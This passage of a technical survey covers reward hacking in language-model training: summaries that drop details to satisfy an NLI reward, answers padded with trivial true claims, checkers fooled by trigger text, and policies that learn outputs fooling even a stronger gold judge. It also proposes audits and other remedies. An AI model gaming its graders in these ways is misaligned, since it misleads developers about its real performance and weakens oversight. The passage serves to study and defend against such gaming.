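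An acknowledged weakness of the judge is that its score treats a character as fixed. Real people change their minds, and the score may penalize a justified change. A simulated patient who never responds to treatment could get a perfect score but would be a poor way to test a chatbot therapist.

### Summaries that leave things out

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a model when an NLI classifier labeled the model's summary as entailed by the article. They used BBC news articles, with each article's opening sentence as the reference summary. Opening sentences often contain details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and earlier work had found that only about 20% of them were entailed, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

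The researchers started from such a model, $\pi_0$, and trained the policy $\pi$ to write a summary $y$ of an article $x$ with the reward

$$(1-\alpha)\log p(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The second term penalizes drift from the original model, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the penalty stronger. Three people rated each of 100 summaries from every version, while the NLI classifier that supplied the reward also scored the whole test set. These are the results for models with 11 billion parameters:

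| | Imitation only | Entailment reward, strong penalty | Entailment reward, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, by the NLI classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Fully supported, by people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Contains the important information, by people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, by people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

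People confirmed a large improvement, and the score on a separate automatic measure based on questions and answers rose from 41.1 to 54.8 with the weak penalty. The summaries became 18% shorter, yet people thought they covered the important information better. The model used more words from the article but hardly copied longer passages.

Training the model on its own summaries also worked much better than using the same classifier to remove unsupported summaries from the imitation data. People judged only 31.3% of the summaries from the model trained on the filtered data to be fully supported.

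The raters were still much stricter than the classifier, partly because they were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation. By their standard, the classifier must have passed at least 50% of the unsupported summaries before training and at least 88% after it. As a share of all summaries, though, these misses hardly changed, from at least 37% to at least 38%. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with their safety judge.

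Most of the remaining failures were small. Of 39 summaries that a majority of raters rejected, 28 added a detail such as a name, number or job title. One described Kevin O'Malley as the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier accepts such details because it learned them during its own training. They point out that training can't remove errors the classifier doesn't detect.

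They also examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict had changed during training, usually from unsupported to entailed. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, for example that the police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter". In 13, it had used vaguer wording, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". These edits make a summary easier to support and less informative.

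This was probably a good trade for the largest model, since people preferred the results. A version with 220 million parameters shortened its summaries much further, to half the length of the reference summaries. With the same settings, the lengths changed only slightly for versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger original model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the drift penalty discourages them more.

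### True but useless answers

A summary can be checked against its source, but a long answer to a factual question usually has no single source to check against. Automatic checkers therefore split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each, and report the share that the evidence supports, called *factual precision*. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this score is easy to inflate. A biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is a human could score 100%. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements scored over 80% while conveying almost nothing.

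Their remedy changes which claims count. It discards claims that follow from one another, and weights each remaining claim $c$ by

$$-\log p(c \mid H)$$

where $H$ is a list of statements that would be true of almost anyone, such as "this is a person". A claim that is nearly certain given the list gets a weight near zero. The checker's verdicts on individual claims stay the same.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into related problems when they used factual precision as a reward. In an early experiment, they asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage such answers, they designed this reward:

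$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the checker finds supported. The last bracket is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rates show how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's:

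| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

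The model rewarded for precision and detail but not relevance had the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it padded its answers with correct general statements that were barely related to the question. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points. A heavy weight on detail brought the padding back even with the relevance term.

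They also warn that rewarding precision leads to short answers. This did happen when the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers, which cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. But reinforcement learning on precision alone raised the count to 30.0. The formula may explain the difference. Its denominator is $T+1$, and the extra 1, which avoids division by zero, also lowers the scores of very short answers. An answer with one correct claim scores 0.5, while one with fifty scores 0.98.

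Comparing reinforcement learning with DPO helps show whether training needs fresh outputs. DPO used pairs of the model's own answers, sampled once. The answers in each pair were roughly equal in length, and the more precise one was preferred. DPO reached 67.8% precision and a 37.8% win rate. Reinforcement learning on precision alone, with new answers sampled at each step, did slightly better on both, but GPT-4o still judged both models' answers less helpful overall than those from before training. No person checked the answers in any of these experiments. The final evaluation used different models from those that supplied the reward, but the same method of splitting and checking claims.

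Other factuality rewards also include something besides truth. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general quality score, a format check and a penalty for excessive length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards each reasoning step that the evidence entails and a correct final answer.

Even a model that receives a reward for correct answers may find it safer not to answer. *KARL* (2026) examines a common scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward for answering is

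$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so declining is the better choice early in training, when the model gets most questions wrong. *KARL* reports that models can get stuck declining before they have had a chance to discover correct answers.

### When a more accurate detector doesn't help

We can tell whether a detector is wrong or merely too narrow by asking whether a perfect version would still accept the bad output. A perfect entailment classifier would reject the summary that gave Kevin O'Malley a job title, because the article doesn't support it. But a perfect fact-checker would still accept the facts about immigration law, and a perfect contradiction detector would still accept the question about pets, because the first checks only whether an output is true and the second only whether it is consistent.

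A more accurate detector can make the second problem worse. Suppose a reply contains six claims, each with a 5% chance of contradicting something said earlier. If the detector catches half of all contradictions, the reply passes 86% of the time. If it catches all of them, the reply passes 74% of the time. A reply with no claims always passes, so the perfect detector strengthens the policy's incentive to avoid making claims. It also strengthens the incentive to get claims right, but avoiding them may be easier to learn.

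A summary can become more truthful by leaving out what readers need, and developers can notice this only if they measure usefulness separately. *MaxIM* has a judge model compare summaries once for truthfulness and once for how much useful information they keep. With a single combined verdict, such a summary could look like an improvement.

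## What keeps training from following the labeler's errors?

Every remedy for a labeler's errors needs information that the labeler lacks, such as fresh labels, known error rates, or examples of its mistakes. The most direct remedy is to retrain the labeler on fresh labels.

### Retraining the labeler

Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the large model chose the better response in each pair. A small reward model was trained on these choices, and the policy was then trained against the small model. The large model also scored the resulting policies, so the experiment shows how well the small models learned to imitate the large one, not how well they matched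 people.

In round one, the policy *overoptimized*, meaning it raised its score from the small reward model in ways that didn't raise its score from the large one. Once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, its score from the large model fell below zero. By round four, a policy that had moved equally far kept a positive score from the large model, provided each round had restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained at the end whatever the researchers tried.

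They compared three design choices:

- **Which data the reward model learns from.** Pooling the pairs from every round worked best. By round four, though, the pool contained four times as many pairs as any single round. A sample from all rounds, kept to the size of one round, did only slightly better than the newest pairs alone. The amount of data therefore seems to have mattered more than the mixture of old and new.
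- **Which reward model the policy trains against.** It can be the newest one or some combination of all the models so far. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores was no better than using the newest. With the larger ones, taking the average or the lowest score came close to pooling the data by round four.
- **Where the policy starts each round.** Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in round two and never recovered, partly because its outputs had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Moving the policy part of the way back to its starting point helped, but it didn't rescue the worst runs.

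Each step of a GRPO run normally starts from the latest policy, so a bad habit learned early remains unless later training removes it.

Gauthier and colleagues, who showed that retraining can also reinforce an error, designed a correction for this. It lowers the scores of outputs that the reward model currently overrates, especially those that would strongly affect the model's next update. Measuring how much the model overrates an output requires the true preferences, so a more practical version uses the change in the model's scores at the last retraining instead. If an output's score fell, the model had probably been overrating it, and the correction lowers the score further.

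They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using another language model to compare answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version that used the true preferences beat ordinary retraining 63% of the time. The other version did so 55% of the time, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. That advantage is small and could easily disappear in another setup. In both versions, the reward model still learned from new labels that came from outside the loop.

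### Which outputs to ask about

People can't label everything a policy produces, but a few well-chosen labels can help a lot. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. The reward came from a classifier that judged from a camera image whether the robot had succeeded. When the classifier was frozen, the robot learned to reach positions that were unlike anything in the classifier's training data and that the classifier wrongly classified as success.

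The researchers tried two remedies. In one, the robot periodically showed a person the image that the classifier had rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and asked whether it was one. The answers then became training data for the classifier. The other remedy needed no answers. It continually retrained the classifier to treat everything the robot did as a failure, in contrast to 80 example images of success. These are the success rates over ten trials:

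| Classifier | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained on people's answers | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained with all the robot's images as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People answered 25 to 75 questions per task, covering fewer than one in 200 images. Singh and colleagues had also tried the common strategy of asking about the images the classifier was least sure of, but it didn't work well. The outputs to check are the ones a labeler wrongly rates highly, because a policy exploits them.

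The combined method's classifier already treated everything the robot did as a failure, so only a "yes" from a person changed the training data, by adding a real success to the positive examples. People were therefore mostly correcting successes that the method had labeled as failures without checking.

### Why the labels have to come from outside

If the old labeler labels the new outputs, the retrained labeler learns the same blind spots. The training records can't reveal the errors either. Moya and colleagues proved that training would produce the same records even if every accepted output were good, so any alarm based on them, such as one for sudden jumps in reward, would also go off when nothing was wrong.

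Knowing that the labeler accepted some failures isn't enough to identify them. For any method of guessing whether a particular accepted reply is good, there is a possible case with real failures that fits the same records and in which the guess is wrong at least half the time.

Training also can't reduce the missed failures without first identifying them. Two cases could produce the same records even though the accepted replies that are good in one are bad in the other. An adjustment that makes the bad replies rarer in one case would then make the good replies rarer in the other. This also applies to penalties for drifting from the original policy, since they rely on the same records.

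Some monitors can still be useful, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee. For example, developers who know that a blank answer can't be correct can catch a policy that earns rewards for blank answers, though that knowledge also comes from outside the labeler.

### Correcting the policy with audits

An *audit* here is an accurate judgment of whether an accepted output is good. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the policy's updates directly, without changing the labeler.

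The simplest version would push down the probability of every failure that an audit finds. But good and bad outputs share the model's parameters, so this can also make good outputs less likely. The researchers therefore remove the part of the push that would change how often the labeler accepts the policy's outputs. In the earlier notation, $p$ is the probability of acceptance, $p_H$ the probability of a missed failure, and $g = \nabla p$ the ordinary update. The corrected update is

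$$g - \lambda P\,\nabla p_H$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction and $P$ removes any component along $g$. The correction leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged at that moment. Every accepted output is either good or a missed failure, so any probability the correction takes from missed failures goes to good outputs. Missed failures become rarer if

$$\lambda\,\lVert P\,\nabla p_H\rVert^2 > g \cdot \nabla p_H$$

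The left side is the strength of the correction, and the right side is how strongly the labeler's reward pushes missed failures up.

To test this, the researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The labeler checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so the model could earn a reward by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from a mix of correct answers, copied hints and answers the labeler would reject.

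After 20 rounds of GRPO without audits, the labeler accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2% were correct.

This is a large effect, but the setup was favorable because the model had only one blind spot to exploit, used it often from the start, and faced audits that were always right. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs would also take people a lot of work. In the chatbot example, the labeler passed 9,040 of the first 10,000 replies, so the method would need 2,260 audits in that round.

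Fewer audits may work if developers choose which replies to audit at random, with known probabilities, and weight each failure they find by one over its chance of selection. If they audit one reply in four, each failure counts four times, and on average the correction is the same as with full audits. If they audit one in a hundred, each failure counts a hundred times, so a few chance findings can dominate an update.

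The method also doesn't fix false alarms, because it audits only accepted outputs. The helpful replies about deafness would still be negatives, and they could keep disappearing even if the correction worked as intended. Finding these false alarms requires auditing flagged outputs too.

### How the other remedies compare

The other remedies need less outside judgment during training, but most of them work against only some kinds of error.

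| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting for known error rates | Random errors | Estimating the rates | Fails when wrong labels match the policy's own mistakes |
| Combining labelers | Errors they don't share | Running several labelers | Labelers share many errors |
| Hardening the labeler on discovered mistakes | Known blind spots and similar ones | Searching and retraining | New searches find new mistakes |
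| Testing before training | Defects that testers think of | Writing test cases | The policy may find other defects |
| Using a trusted oracle at some steps | Most errors, if used often enough | The oracle's verdicts | The policy may keep exploiting the labeler |
| Keeping curated examples | Any error, by diluting it | Little | Leaves the wrong labels in place |
| Stopping early | Any error that grows with training | Lost improvement | Needs an independent check to know when |

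**Known error rates.** If errors are random, some algebra removes their effect on the average reward. Let $r$ be 1 when the labeler passes an output and 0 when it flags it. As before, $a$ is the false-alarm rate and $m$ the share of failures that the labeler misses. The corrected reward is

$$\frac{r-m}{1-a-m}$$

If the labeler flags a fraction $a$ of acceptable outputs and passes a fraction $m$ of failures, the rewards can be corrected to average 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for failures. With $a=0.2$ and $m=0.1$, a pass counts as 1.29 and a flag as −0.14. As $1-a-m$ approaches zero, these values grow in magnitude and the rewards become very noisy.

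Developers have to apply this correction after GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Those steps would otherwise undo it, because they give the same advantages however the reward is rescaled. Gupta and Joshi describe another version that needs only the false-alarm rate, which developers can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. In a test where researchers added false alarms for certain answer formats, this version raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1 to 3 points.

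The same correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody had tested either version on failures that the labeler misses and the policy could learn to trigger.

Combining labelers helps only when they make different mistakes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses several reward models to search for low-quality responses that get high scores, then adds those responses to the training data. This made reinforcement learning more stable and improved the policy, but training took about three times the usual compute. The search can also miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it, and combining labelers can't fix those errors either.

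Some methods for combining judges give less weight to those that tend to agree with one another. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method beat a majority vote on most benchmarks. Another study found that such methods recovered at most 11% of what a panel of judges lost through shared errors. Neither study used the combined judges in training.

**Hardening the labeler.** The best evidence comes from the judge described earlier, which led five of ten runs to collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining it on short pieces of text known to fool it cut the average number of answers it wrongly accepted per run from 655 to 42. Wrong acceptances had caused eight collapses on two datasets, and the hardened judge prevented all of them. But a new search found other pieces of text that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time. The policy didn't find them during these runs, though a longer run or a stronger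 policy might.

Hardening can also help when the labeler gives scores. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters changed less during training when the reward model had been hardened, and a language model acting as judge still preferred them to models trained with ordinary reward models. People might disagree with that judge, but a model that improves while changing less probably depends less on exploiting the labeler's errors.

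Some defects are easy to find before training. Ray built deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics, software commands and code, then generated wrong answers designed to get past them. The mathematics checker accepted 83% of these, mostly because it took the first number in an answer as the result. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and stricter number matching reduced it to zero on the test cases.

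The method also found a gap in a real checker, math-verify, which accepted all ten answers that mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. Whether that is an error depends on what the developers asked for. A stricter checker rejected those ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers in the test, but it could read fewer answer formats, so it might raise more false alarms on more varied answers.

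For code, testing sample programs can show which tasks need better tests. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's study, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the rewards for wrong code.

Developers may have an accurate checker that is too expensive to use at every training step, but using it at some steps can still help. Egashira and colleagues alternated between an accurate checker and their faulty arithmetic checkers. When the faulty checker alone had made accuracy level off, using the accurate one at one step in ten let training recover, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. When the faulty checker had caused a collapse, they needed the accurate one at every second step.

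In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the steps it graded gave no training signal, and the policy learned only from the oracle. This protects accuracy, but if the trigger were harmful, an oracle that checked only the final number wouldn't remove it.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study of majority-vote training in which the researchers obtained correct labels from an outside source for 20% of the problems. This prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

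**Curated examples.** Keeping human-checked examples in the training data limits the influence of the labeler's newest mistakes. In the chatbot example, keeping even the imperfect first batch more than halved the share of false alarms among the negatives, and a curated set with fewer errors would reduce it further. But adding these examples doesn't correct any wrong labels, and old negatives become less relevant as the policy changes. Taking some negatives from the initial model, as one self-rewarding method did, has a similar limit, because the same labeler still chooses them.

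Adolphs and colleagues kept their curated data in the second round, so we can't tell from their results how much it protected the policy. Wolf and colleagues' experiment with pooled data is related evidence, but they used the old examples to train the reward model, and the new examples also had outside labels.

**Stopping early.** In round one of that experiment, stopping before the score from the large model collapsed would have given a better policy. The small reward model couldn't show when to stop, because the policy still scored well on it. Stopping early also doesn't fix blind spots the policy already exploited at the start. A falling measure doesn't always mean training is failing, as He and colleagues found with their arithmetic puzzles.

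### A routine for each round

Several of these remedies depend on knowing how often the labeler is wrong about the current policy's outputs. Developers could measure this in every round:

1. Generate and label the new outputs, and record the share $F$ that the labeler flags.
2. Before training on them, draw one random sample from the flagged outputs and another from those that passed.
3. Mix the samples and have people judge them without seeing the labeler's verdicts. A program or another model could do this instead if people have checked its accuracy on similar outputs.
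4. Calculate the share $v$ of flagged outputs that are acceptable and the share $w$ of passed outputs that are real failures.
5. Have the new policy answer a fixed set of prompts, and score the answers on something the labeler had no part in, such as whether they help the user.

The judgments also give the two error rates:

$$a = \frac{Fv}{Fv+(1-F)(1-w)}, \qquad m = \frac{(1-F)w}{(1-F)w+F(1-v)}$$

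In the chatbot's first batch, the labeler flagged 9.6% of the replies. It was wrong about 19% of the replies it flagged and 2.4% of those it passed. This means it flagged 2% of the acceptable replies (the false-alarm rate) and missed 22% of the failures (the miss rate). After insults had declined, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of still 2% but a miss rate of 66%. The share of failures among the passed replies fell slightly over the same period, so that figure alone wouldn't have shown that the miss rate had risen.

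### How many audits does this take?

Suppose the true miss rate is 5%, and developers want to estimate it to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for a proportion gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 457$$

But the miss rate is a share of real failures, so the sample must contain 457 real failures. If 10% of outputs are failures, finding that many takes about 4,570 audits of randomly chosen outputs. If 1% are failures, it takes about 45,700, so measuring the miss rate precisely requires more audits as the policy improves. Sampling flagged and passed outputs separately saves only around a tenth of this work, because missed failures are rare among the outputs that pass.

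The shares $v$ and $w$ take much less work to measure. If 5% of passed outputs are failures, auditing 457 passed outputs would estimate that share to within two points. Auditing 100 flagged outputs would estimate the share of false alarms to within 8 points in the chatbot's first batch and 9 points in the later one, which is easily enough to distinguish 19% from 67%. At one minute per output, both samples would take a little over nine hours. For a GRPO run with hundreds of steps, developers would probably have to repeat the audits at intervals, as Mahmoud and colleagues did every 25 steps.

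Random samples often miss rare blind spots. If a blind spot accounts for 0.1% of the outputs that pass, 457 random audits have a 63% chance of including no example of it. Developers can also audit the outputs the labeler rates most highly, as Singh and colleagues did, but this sample gives a biased estimate of the error rates. They should keep the two samples separate, or weight each output to correct for its chance of selection.

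The auditors' mistakes matter more as failures become rare, for the same reason that the labeler's do. A second person should therefore check each reported failure before anyone concludes that the labeler missed it.

If developers use the audits to retrain the labeler or correct the policy, those audits stop being an independent check, because training can start to follow the auditor's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge the researchers used as their standard. Developers therefore have to keep some audits out of training, and at least some of these should come from a different source than the audits used in training.
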